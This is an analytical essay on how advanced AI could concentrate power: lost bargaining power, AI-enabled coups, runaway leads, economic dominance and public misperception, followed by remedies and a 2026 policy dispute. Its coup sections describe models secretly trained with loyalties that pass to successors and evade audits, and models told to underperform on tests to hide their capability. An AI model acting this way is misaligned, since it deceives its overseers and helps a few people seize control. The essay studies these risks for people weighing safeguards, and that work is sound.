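Norway's government has also always needed its people. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of its revenue, most of the rest comes from the ordinary economy, and Norwegians staff the army and the ministries. Even Saudi Arabia's government, which gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil, needs soldiers and officials. Oil states therefore show what happens when a government needs its taxpayers less, but no country has yet had a government that needs hardly anyone.

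AI could be worse than oil in other ways. Governments like Saudi Arabia's have a reason to develop other industries and educate people to work in them because oil runs out, but AI will not run out, and it keeps improving. Many countries might also suffer the resource curse without receiving the revenue. If a country's firms replace their staff with foreign AI, its government loses income tax while the profits, and perhaps most of the tax on them, go abroad.

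### Voters, rivals and the pace of change

One objection is that voters would keep their legal authority. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Voters are already using their authority over AI. In 2026, 43 cities voted to restrict building data centres, and in a CNBC survey 52 per cent of registered voters wanted companies to pause developing advanced AI until Congress had passed rules for it. If people can see that they are losing leverage, they can vote for protections while they still have it.

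Voting might protect people whose work is no longer needed, as it protects pensioners, but a vote has force only because officials, judges and soldiers carry out the result. Pensioners also live in a society that still needs their children to work, fight and pay tax, so their case doesn't show how well a vote would protect people when nobody is needed. Drago and Laine would distrust any arrangement that left people comfortable but powerless, however generous it seemed at first. Still, a government would have to break the law to ignore an election, and it could not easily do so while people held most of the posts. The vote is therefore a strong protection while AI is replacing people and a much weaker one afterwards.

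Owners of AI also have rival interests, as the New York primary showed, and AI companies can be rivals with governments too. The US defence department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, expects AI to make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the army, government and business within 20 years, and asks whom it will obey. In this dispute, Anthropic refused the government much as a soldier might refuse an order. But the company's leaders, whom the public did not choose, made that decision, and the government threatened Anthropic's business in return.

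A lead in wealth does not last forever. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of England's landed aristocracy, which was far richer than the industrialists when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to them. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* points out that the lead among AI laboratories keeps changing hands.

Rivalry among powerful people protects everyone else only if the rivals need ordinary people's help. The industrialists who displaced the aristocracy needed millions of workers, who could form unions and demand the vote. Owners of AI labour might need allies with chips or land instead. Drago and Laine argue that competition between states could make things worse, because a state that taxed AI heavily to support its people might fall behind one that didn't.

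Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question how soon any of this could happen. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. Mint's columnist observes that AI can solve famous problems in mathematics, but the columnist's bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a failed transfer.

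If they are right, governments will still need officials, soldiers and taxpayers long after AI could in principle replace them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects instead that theories of gradual disempowerment take uninterrupted technical progress for granted. The progress of 2026 makes that assumption easier to accept, but it is much weaker evidence that a tax office or an army can reorganise around AI in a few years.

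Competition could speed up the reorganisation. Anthropic has launched a joint venture, Ode, that places its engineers inside ordinary companies to get those companies using AI. A government that feared a rival's automated army would be in more of a hurry than those companies are. But a slow change may be harder to resist than a fast one. If a ministry lets its staff shrink by a tenth each year, about a third of them will be left after ten years, and the public may not have had an obvious reason to protest in any of those years.

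## How a very small group could take control

People could lose their bargaining power gradually, without anyone planning it. A few people could also take control deliberately, by using AI to seize a government or by growing too rich for any government to restrain. Nobody has done either, so the case for worrying rests on arguments, historical comparisons and some simple arithmetic. Most of it also concerns AI more capable than today's. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, said in an interview with the organization that if AI never improved again, power would probably concentrate only as much as it has before.

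### What counts as extreme

80,000 Hours calls power concentration extreme when a very small group makes the important decisions about the future and nobody can remove it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, gives three conditions that are easier to check: AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower most people, and the result must be so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

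| Case | Do a few gain power through AI? | Do most people lose their say? | Is it irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company with a monopoly on AI chips | Yes | No, though customers pay too much | No, since regulators can break it up and rivals can appear |
| An ordinary dictatorship | Usually not | Only in one country | No, since generals can depose a dictator |
| A country that AI has made richer than all others combined | Yes, if a country counts as one actor | Possibly, outside that country | Possibly |

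Almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, but under many different governments, often rivals. Each dictator also depends on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who might turn against the regime. Stead and Hobbs point out that loyal AI systems could do these people's work. Such a regime might also outlast its ruler, because AI could go on pursuing the ruler's aims indefinitely.

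A country that dominates all others is the hardest case to classify. Stead and Hobbs allow the single actor to be a country, so a permanently dominant one could qualify even if its citizens still voted. 80,000 Hours would count it only if a handful of people controlled the country. No one is close to such dominance today, since no country earns more than about a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

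### How AI could help someone stage a coup

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from Forethought, which studies very advanced AI, describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace people with AI that obeys only the leader, someone could hide a loyalty inside AI that others trust, or a few people could have AI capabilities that nobody else has.

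An army could end up with robots that obey one person even if nobody planned a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a hostile rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey presidential orders, and everyone wants them in service quickly. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never decide which takes priority. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some circumstances.

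It is hard to write a better rule for when military robots should refuse orders. Robots that accept a president's word that an order is legal will help with a coup, but they may be useless in a war if they refuse every order they suspect is illegal. In a constitutional crisis, the courts and the legislature may disagree about what the law requires.

Plotters might need to control only a small part of an army. 80,000 Hours cites coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon in the 1960s, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten in Ghana in 1981. Such small forces can win if they stop everyone else from coordinating. An officer who believes the plotters have already won has little reason to risk bloodshed by resisting. A large democracy would presumably be much harder to take over than these young states, but a plotter there might still not need a fully automated army.

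Hadshar's interviewer objected that armies adopt new technology slowly. Hadshar found this worrying, because an army with little practice in vetting AI might suddenly have to adopt it quickly. The United States built the atomic bomb within a few years because it feared Germany would get one first.

Public scrutiny might stop a president from openly demanding personal control of the army's robots, but it would not stop someone who secretly made the robots loyal to themselves. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced most of its researchers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive. That model helps build its successor and passes the loyalty on, and eventually the army buys a descendant to run its robots. Even careful testing by the army might miss the loyalty, because by then the model may be good at passing tests.

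Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until they can act on them, though in 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover. Detection may well keep up as models improve. Auditors can test a model in a wide range of situations, study its internal workings and search its training data for signs of tampering. They would be at a disadvantage if the company gave them too little access, or if its AI was much better than theirs. Secretly giving a model such aims is also difficult while many people work on it, so a company's staff give some protection against its leader.

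Exclusive access to very powerful AI could help someone seize power even if the army had no robots. The AI could design weapons without human engineers, who might warn the public. It could also find weaknesses in a constitution and plan how to exploit them. If the army did have robots, the AI might be able to hack them.

Forethought expects fewer AI projects to have access to the most capable models, and fewer people within each project. Rising costs could reduce the number of companies at the frontier, and a government might merge those that remain. Within a company, safety rules could keep most employees away from the most dangerous models, while the chief executive could demand an exemption. Outsiders might not know how capable these models were, because someone who controlled a model could tell it to do badly on tests.

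These methods can reinforce one another. In a scenario from Forethought, the head of a US government AI project replaces its researchers with AI that answers only to him. He then has it build a hidden loyalty to him into all future systems. No outside organisation can detect it, because the project's AI is far ahead of everyone else's. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the project head orders the army's robots to surround the White House.

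| Method | Who is best placed to use it | What they already control |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers loyal to one leader | Heads of state and military commanders | The institution that uses the AI |
| Hidden loyalties | Heads of AI companies | How the models are trained |
| Exclusive access | Company executives and senior officials | Who may use the strongest models |

An ordinary user controls none of these things. A ChatGPT subscriber cannot decide whom an army's robots obey, and gets each new model at the same time as millions of other people, including the police and political opponents. Money alone doesn't help much, because a billionaire can rent far more agents than a student but cannot rent a model that its developer refuses to release. Some people who don't run an AI company, such as a senior employee or a foreign spy, are exceptions because they can tamper with its model.

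### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

Nobody has exclusive access while several companies have similar models. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. A gap of that size could matter much more once AI greatly speeds up AI research.

Suppose that a second company reaches every level of capability *d* months after the leader. If capability doubles every *T* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

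2^(*d*/*T*)

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| Year | 1.19 times |
| Six months | 1.41 times |
| Three months | 2 times |
| Month | 8 times |
| Week | About 8,000 times |

A three-month lead over a rival gives an AI company a larger advantage when capability, measured here as how much useful work a company's AI does in a day, grows faster. If two companies compete in a contest where each one's chance of winning is proportional to its capability, the leader has a 54 per cent chance when capability doubles yearly and an 89 per cent chance when it doubles monthly.

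The advantage appears because the leader speeds up first. When its AI becomes good enough to double capability every month, the follower is still three months away from that point. By the time the follower gets there, the leader's capability has doubled three times.

Such an advantage would be especially dangerous if people came to rely on AI for protection from other AI, as Cotra expects. Auditors may need it to catch fraud that AI makes too fast and subtle for people to notice, and armies may need it to defend against other armies' AI. If one company's AI became vastly better than everyone else's, no other AI could adequately protect people from it. In Cotra's example, we might then have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude".

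The leading company could sell its best AI or keep it. If it sold the AI to the government, the police and the army would depend on that one company. If the AI was loyal to the chief executive, Cotra says, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the whole government. If the company kept the AI, it might use a huge AI workforce to develop weapons that threatened even the American military.

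The leader's opportunity may be brief, though. If capability doubles every month for half a year and then stops, a follower three months behind catches up three months after the leader stops. The leader would have to turn its temporary advantage into something permanent before then. It might do this quickly by breaking into a rival's computers. Developing weapons would take longer because it requires factories, materials and tests, and better AI can speed these up only so far.

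Linch, who commented on Cotra's post, thinks it much more likely that the government will at least partly nationalise the AI companies and decide what their models are trained to do. The danger would then come from the head of government instead of the chief executive.

### How one economy could outgrow the rest

A country or company might also come to dominate the world without attacking anyone. Suppose that it produces 1 per cent of the world's output and grows 30 percentage points a year faster than everyone else, with growth compounding continuously. After *t* years, the ratio of its output to everyone else's is

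*R* = (1/99) × *e*^(0.3*t*)

It produces half the world's output when *R* = 1, which happens after ln(99)/0.3 years, or about 15.

| Years | Share of world output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 15 | 48% |
| 20 | 80% |
| 30 | 99% |

The fast-growing economy would still look fairly harmless after five years. But no large economy has ever kept growing 30 percentage points faster than the world as a whole. China grew about 7 points faster in its best decades, and at that rate an economy would take 66 years to go from 1 per cent of world output to half.

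In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson explains how AI might make such a lead possible. Today, an economy cannot quickly turn its output into more workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, it could, and those workers would produce still more output. Growth would then accelerate as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

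*Y* = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the economy's output at the start, *Y* is its output after *t* years, and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose *k* is 0.02 and two economies that do not trade with each other start with outputs of 1.5 and 1. At first, the larger grows by 3 per cent a year and the smaller by 2 per cent. After 30 years, their outputs are 15 and 2.5, so the larger economy has gone from 1.5 times the size of the smaller to 6 times. If both had grown at the same steady rate, it would still be 1.5 times the size.

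The formula can describe only a limited period, because output eventually becomes infinite. Davidson also notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth so much. Even if it does, several things could stop one economy from outgrowing the rest:

- Everyone else could trade. If bigger economies grow faster, a country with a quarter of world output loses to a trading bloc with the other three-quarters. A country or bloc would need more than half to be sure of pulling ahead.
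- The leader may depend on foreign suppliers. If the United States cut off trade, it would have to work out for itself how to make ASML's chip-printing machines.
- Other countries could copy the leader's technology, which is usually easier than inventing it.
- Members of a dominant bloc might fear the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25.
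- Other countries could use force, and a company's own government could tax it heavily or break it up.

The 15-year example assumes that the first obstacle does not arise. An economy that starts with 1 per cent of output can keep growing 30 points faster only if the other 99 per cent cannot obtain similar AI. A large country would need a smaller increase in its share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar change would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

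Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Suppose American companies have the best AI, but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. The companies would earn a lot by advising a German factory on how to build better robots. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. The American government could ban such sales, but this would cost its companies much of their revenue and might send their customers to Chinese rivals.

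A country would therefore need an unusually determined and well-coordinated government to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks this could happen if a small group had already seized power there, or if an alliance of democracies tried to leave authoritarian countries behind. A group that has taken over one country in a coup may therefore use economic growth to extend its control to all the others. Davidson thinks it less likely that a single company could outgrow the world, but still "strikingly plausible".

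### How people might fail to notice

Most people have reason to resist extreme power concentration, but 80,000 Hours worries that they will fail to understand what is happening in time or to act together. It calls this epistemic interference, although some of it could happen unintentionally.

The simplest way for a company to avoid opposition is to hide what its internal models can do, which gives outsiders little to object to. Rapid change could also limit opposition, since people might be unable to follow events without the best AI. They would then depend more on AI advisers, which might favour the companies that built them, either deliberately or because of how they were trained. A company could also try to win over particular decision-makers, perhaps by giving each member of Congress a different argument, along with money and AI help for the next election campaign.

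80,000 Hours imagines a president who wants to block a merger between two AI companies. A government council relies on AI from one of the companies, and that AI's economic forecasts predict that blocking the merger would lead to collapse and a Chinese victory. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, which mostly run on weaker models from the same two companies, and hear that the merger is in the national interest. The president's proposal fails quietly, without any break-in or violence.

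Hadshar expects elections would probably continue in a country like the United States. AI systems from the big technology companies might help parties choose their candidates, who would compete by promising larger payments to the unemployed. Voters might be content as they grew richer, while a few people privately decided foreign policy and investment.

Experiments on persuasion give only limited support to this worry. AI was better than people at changing opinions in a single conversation, but most of the effect had faded ten months later. But an AI adviser that people consulted every day would not need a lasting effect, because it could keep repeating its arguments. Competition offers some protection, since people who distrust one company's chatbot can ask another's. That protection would weaken if only one company had AI good enough to understand what was going on.

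80,000 Hours says that researchers have studied epistemic interference less than coups or economic dominance, and that some of its suspected causes may turn out not to matter. It doubts that interference alone could produce an extreme concentration of power, and thinks interference would mainly weaken people's resistance to the other routes.

### What could keep power distributed

Most of these routes depend on one developer getting far ahead. As 80,000 Hours accepts, that may never happen if automation speeds up AI research only a little.

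This objection looks weaker than it did in 2025. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes this passage but argues that people should ignore what the labs say about AI's risks, because the labs call for caution and then release stronger models. Even if Amodei is right about the speed, he describes the change as happening across the industry. If every leading company speeds up at about the same time, the fast doubling that makes a lead dangerous has arrived, but no company has exclusive access to it.

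Rivals could also catch up by copying or stealing. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed releasing it for safety reasons, the AI or the techniques behind it might well leak or be stolen. A theft would probably not spread power very widely, since running many copies of such a model takes a lot of compute. The most likely thief is a large state, so the result might be two dominant powers instead of one. And if AI replaced most of a company's staff, fewer people could leak its secrets.

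The strongest obstacle to a company's leader taking control is probably resistance from those now in power. A government has good reason to use its army, courts and regulators against a company that might replace it. These institutions offer less protection against a head of government, who already commands some of them.

Plotters might also worry that their own AI would disobey them and seize power for itself. The same worry could make armies and companies slower to rely on AI. Better methods of controlling AI would therefore remove the danger of it seizing power for itself, but make it more useful to a small group that wanted to seize power.

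### How likely it is

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, written for Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) estimated about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and reliably does what the people in control of it intend.

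Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 percentage points, or roughly a third of the total. The figure is this low mainly because nonplus thinks a company's own government could notice the danger and act against the company. Routes that involve a head of government account for more than half of the total. In one of the two most likely of these, an autocracy gets ahead of democracies in AI. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company.

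nonplus describes these numbers as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, with wide ranges. No one has a record of similar cases to check them against. The order of the routes may be more informative than the exact figures, because it rests on reasoning that others can examine.

The 23 per cent figure also depends on its two assumptions. If there were a 50 per cent chance that both would hold, the overall probability would be about 12 per cent, plus any risk that remained if either failed. Opinions about the first assumption vary widely. According to Patel, Christiano thinks there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if development does not slow down.

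A larger survey with a much broader question, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give their ratings and reasons anonymously, read the others' responses, and can then revise their own. Experts rated the severity of risks in their own areas of expertise. On average, they gave the centralisation of power an 18 per cent chance (95 per cent confidence interval 12 to 25 per cent) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments took no further measures against AI's risks.

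This 18 per cent isn't evidence for or against nonplus's 23 per cent. The experts' category also covered unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of the world's annual output, so a harm could qualify without a small group controlling anything. The experts also looked only five years ahead, while nonplus considered the rest of the century.

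The survey is better evidence of how worried experts are about power compared with other risks. When asked to choose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent included the centralisation of power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. The experts thought practical, cost-effective measures would reduce the chance of catastrophe from it by 7 percentage points, to 11 per cent, compared with a reduction of about 10 points for dangerous AI capabilities. One expert called this risk especially persistent because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it, which is difficult to change by technical means alone.

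## Whether wider access is the remedy

If power concentrates because a few people have much better AI than everyone else, or much more of it, the obvious remedy is to give more people access, but this can also help people do harm. For example, a model that can find a security flaw in a hospital's software can help attackers as well as the hospital. A developer that withholds such a model keeps the power for itself and its chosen partners, but releasing it would also give it to the few people who would use it to do enormous harm.

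### Restriction, defence and balance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" gives a well-known argument for fearing the spread of dangerous technology. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a white ball is a technology that greatly helps people and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* explains, Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

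The hypothesis is that continued progress will eventually make such devastation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which is roughly the world as it is now. Police cannot reliably stop crimes before they happen, no authority can make all countries cooperate, and among billions of people a few want to cause destruction. Nuclear weapons happen to need rare materials and large factories, but in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, individuals or small groups could make something equally destructive. General protection against black balls would take far stronger preventive policing and global governance, and whoever ran these would have power that existing checks might fail to restrain. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against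 relying too much on governance.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a different remedy in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Buterin thought that both AI enthusiasts and people who feared AI had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", as Unchained quotes him. He wanted to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure software. Nobody has to decide who deserves clean air, so this kind of protection doesn't need a powerful gatekeeper.

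If a billion people had a dangerous tool and one in 100 million would use it for mass murder, there would be ten attackers. If defences stop each attacker independently with probability *q*, the chance that they stop all *n* attackers is *q*^*n*.

| Attackers | Share that defences stop | Chance that no attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% |

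Restriction and policing lower the number of attackers, while Buterin's defences raise the share of attackers who fail. In this example, a tenfold improvement in either does about the same good, but better defences don't give anyone control over everyone else. However, some attacks may have no good defence, and defences take time to build. A company can patch its software in days, but refitting the ventilation of every school and office would take years.

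Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, accepts some central control. He suggests starting with legal liability. If that proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The cut would affect all large AI hardware at once, so that nobody could exempt their own.

Dean Ball thinks power should be balanced, neither fully centralised nor fully decentralised. He borrows the idea from America's founders, who wanted to use one person's ambition to check another's. Under his principles, people should keep their autonomy in using AI, even if that means somewhat less security and growth, and should answer for any misuse. The law should favour individuals and small organisations where it can. Governments and companies should act collectively only against a small class of serious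 risks, and as narrowly as possible. When an AI agent endangers bystanders or their property, others should be able to trace it to a responsible person or organisation, though people should still be able to use AI anonymously in many settings.

Ball admits that these principles conflict with one another. They also leave open who decides which risks are serious enough for collective action, and making that decision is a form of power.

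### Whether a single developer would be safer

80,000 Hours argues against concentration but says it might have some advantages. A developer without competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety. If one country held all the power, great powers could not go to war with each other. And if only one organisation had AI that could help design a biological weapon, terrorists would find it harder to get access to that AI.

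These advantages come only after someone has won, and the struggle to win could make both racing and misuse worse. In the contest formula, suppose two equal sides compete for a prize worth *V*, and each bears the cost of its own effort. The first side chooses its effort *x* to maximise *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*, where *y* is the other side's effort. It increases *x* until the gain from one more unit of effort, *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)², equals the cost of that unit, which is 1. Both sides make the same choice, so each spends *V*/4. If the prize becomes ten times as valuable, each side spends ten times as much.

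A company competing for permanent control of the future, or trying to stop a rival from getting it, would have reason to take much bigger risks than one that might skip a week of safety tests for a few months of extra sales. It might also use its AI to sabotage the rival. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether concentrated power would increase or reduce the other dangers of AI overall, but points out that some measures help with both problems. For example, auditing a model for hidden aims makes it harder for a person or another AI to tamper with the model.

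Cotra considered trying to keep several companies equally capable, but noted that closer competition leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe. Keeping them equal would also be hard.

### What each remedy would change

The argument that AI will concentrate power depends on unequal access to AI (premise 2), gains that last (premise 3), wealth that turns into political power (premise 4) and checks that fail (premise 5). Most remedies target one or two of these premises, and nearly all could unintentionally make someone more powerful.

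| Measure | Premise it attacks | Whom it could strengthen by mistake | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | Attackers, and owners of large amounts of compute | In wide use |
| Public compute | 2 | The government that allocates it | Small programmes |
| Selling every internal model | 2 and 3 | Attackers and the richest customers | Proposal |
| AI that obeys the law over its owner | 5 | Whoever controls the law | Proposal |
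| Disclosure and whistleblower protection | 5 | Rivals who learn a company's secrets | Law in California |
| Competition law | 3 | Foreign rivals | Existing law |
| Taxes and shared ownership | 4 | The government | Taxes exist, public stakes in AI companies mostly a proposal |
| Collective bargaining over data | 3 | AI companies that can afford the data | Mostly a proposal |

*Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a column attacking Anthropic, argues that open-weight models let small businesses innovate without paying a few Silicon Valley gatekeepers. Such models do limit what a gatekeeper can charge or forbid. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after learning that attackers are using it, and anyone can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Vincent and colleagues doubt that openness is enough to spread power, because the best closed models may stay ahead and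 because it takes capital to profit from an open one. Open models are still months behind, so users who switch to them to avoid a company's prices get a less capable model.

**Public compute.** Governments could narrow the gap in how much AI people and companies can use by paying for people's use. Unlike a price cut, this would change people's shares of AI labour. If a government gave $100 a month for AI to both a person who spends $20 a month and a company that spends $120,000, the company would still have about 1,000 times as much to spend as the person, down from 6,000 times. Giving $100 a month to every American adult would cost roughly $320 billion a year.

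Existing programmes, such as the pilot that the US National Science Foundation began in 2024, are much smaller and mostly serve researchers. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, which would spread compute among governments more than among individuals.

**Selling internal models.** Cotra would require AI companies to let anyone buy any model they use internally. Unlike open weights, this would directly target the leader's exclusive access. A model such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to chosen partners, poses a difficulty. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Under Cotra's rule, a company that would not sell such a model could not use it either, so the rule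 could slow the leaders down or tempt them to release something dangerous. It would also need some control on prices, since a company could otherwise comply by charging more than almost anyone could pay.

In a milder version from 80,000 Hours, companies would share a model widely if that is safe, and otherwise only with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. Choosing those bodies would be contentious. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes a public dispute in June over whether national security justified restricting access to the strongest American models.

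**AI that obeys the law.** Cotra's other proposal leaves the strongest AI with its owner but limits what the owner can do with it. Companies would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop even the chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. Such a model would refuse to help a chief executive with a coup, but it might help a head of government who could rewrite the law, so this rule protects people better against companies than against governments. It also doesn't stop anyone from gaining power legally, such as by lobbying or growing richer than everyone else.

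**Disclosure and whistleblowers.** Both of Cotra's rules depend on outsiders being able to check that companies comply. According to The Decoder, California's AI transparency law, SB 53, introduced disclosure rules and whistleblower protections in 2026. 80,000 Hours favors transparency partly because people seeking power would have trouble exploiting it.

But a company can technically comply with such a law without revealing much. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. Whistleblower protection also becomes less useful as AI replaces the employees who could report wrongdoing.

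Competition regulators can block mergers and stop a dominant supplier from shutting out rivals, which makes a lead harder to preserve. But if they broke up a leading laboratory, the successors might race one another, and a foreign competitor might overtake them all. Competition law also forbids many agreements between competitors. This protects customers from price-fixing, but it can hinder people who want to bargain collectively or companies that want to agree to slow down.

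**Collective bargaining over data.** An AI company loses almost nothing by doing without one reporter's articles, but losing the whole profession's would hurt it. Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers and artists to form organisations that negotiate how AI companies may use their work, what the companies must report and what they pay. Members would also try to stop companies from getting the same material without permission. They ask governments to confirm that these organisations do not break competition law. Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone would be enough, partly because AI companies have so much political influence.

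Producers have already won some money through the courts. According to Wilcox, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated books. That is about 0.1 per cent of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation when it listed its shares in November 2026. A start-up could not have paid that much, so if data become expensive for everyone, the largest AI companies may face fewer rivals.

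**Taxes and shared ownership.** Taxing large fortunes would leave their owners with less to spend on politics, although economists disagree about how much of a tax on capital workers would bear through lower wages. Shared ownership would give the public a stake in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take such stakes. In June 2026, Fortune reported that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, had called the proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation.

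A tenth of Anthropic at its listing value would be worth about $440 to each American. A tenth of the $30 trillion that Amodei once imagined for the whole industry would be worth almost $9,000. Public shares would therefore be worth the most in the scenario where people most needed the money. Voting shares would give the government control over the companies, which might help a president who wanted too much power, while non-voting shares would leave control with the founders. Either way, a government that relied on the dividends would have less reason to restrain the companies.

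### The 2026 dispute over pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower improvement in AI so that safety work could catch up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Some of the cooperation between companies would need government support because competition law might otherwise prevent it.

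Sacks responded within a day. He told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for a suspension of competition law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. On 29 September, the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relied largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

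On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined possible legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally.
- Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would have access similar to that of employees.
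- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Models would have to meet safety thresholds before companies made them more capable.

The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman want companies to keep competing, partly to prevent a concentration of power. They also say OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories were being as careful.

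Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He had made the same accusation about Anthropic a year earlier (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Trump's objection was almost the opposite. In September, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that, if strongly implemented, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy" (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). The two objections could both be right if they apply to different parts of the plan, but the same rules cannot both entrench the leading companies and ruin them.

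### When safety rules protect incumbents

Sacks's main argument is that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs more easily than small companies. Suppose a rule required audits, evaluators and risk reports that cost $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. Such a rule would protect incumbents even if they asked for it with good intentions.

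Much of the problem disappears if small companies are exempt or pay less. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill, would base its audit requirements on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN. Sacks objects that Amodei's approach would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei is proposing legislation for frontier AI, so the strength of that objection depends on which models Congress would cover. A generous exemption carries a risk, because small models that people can download and alter may also be dangerous.

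The waiting period would mostly constrain the leaders. If capability doubles every month, a three-month lead makes the leader's AI eight times as capable as its rival's. If each doubling requires a new model, and both companies must also wait three months before using each model to build the next, a doubling takes four months. The same three-month lead then makes the leader's AI only 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as capable. A shared wait could weaken the feedback that might let one developer pull away from the others, although it would not stop the leader from using its newest model for other purposes.

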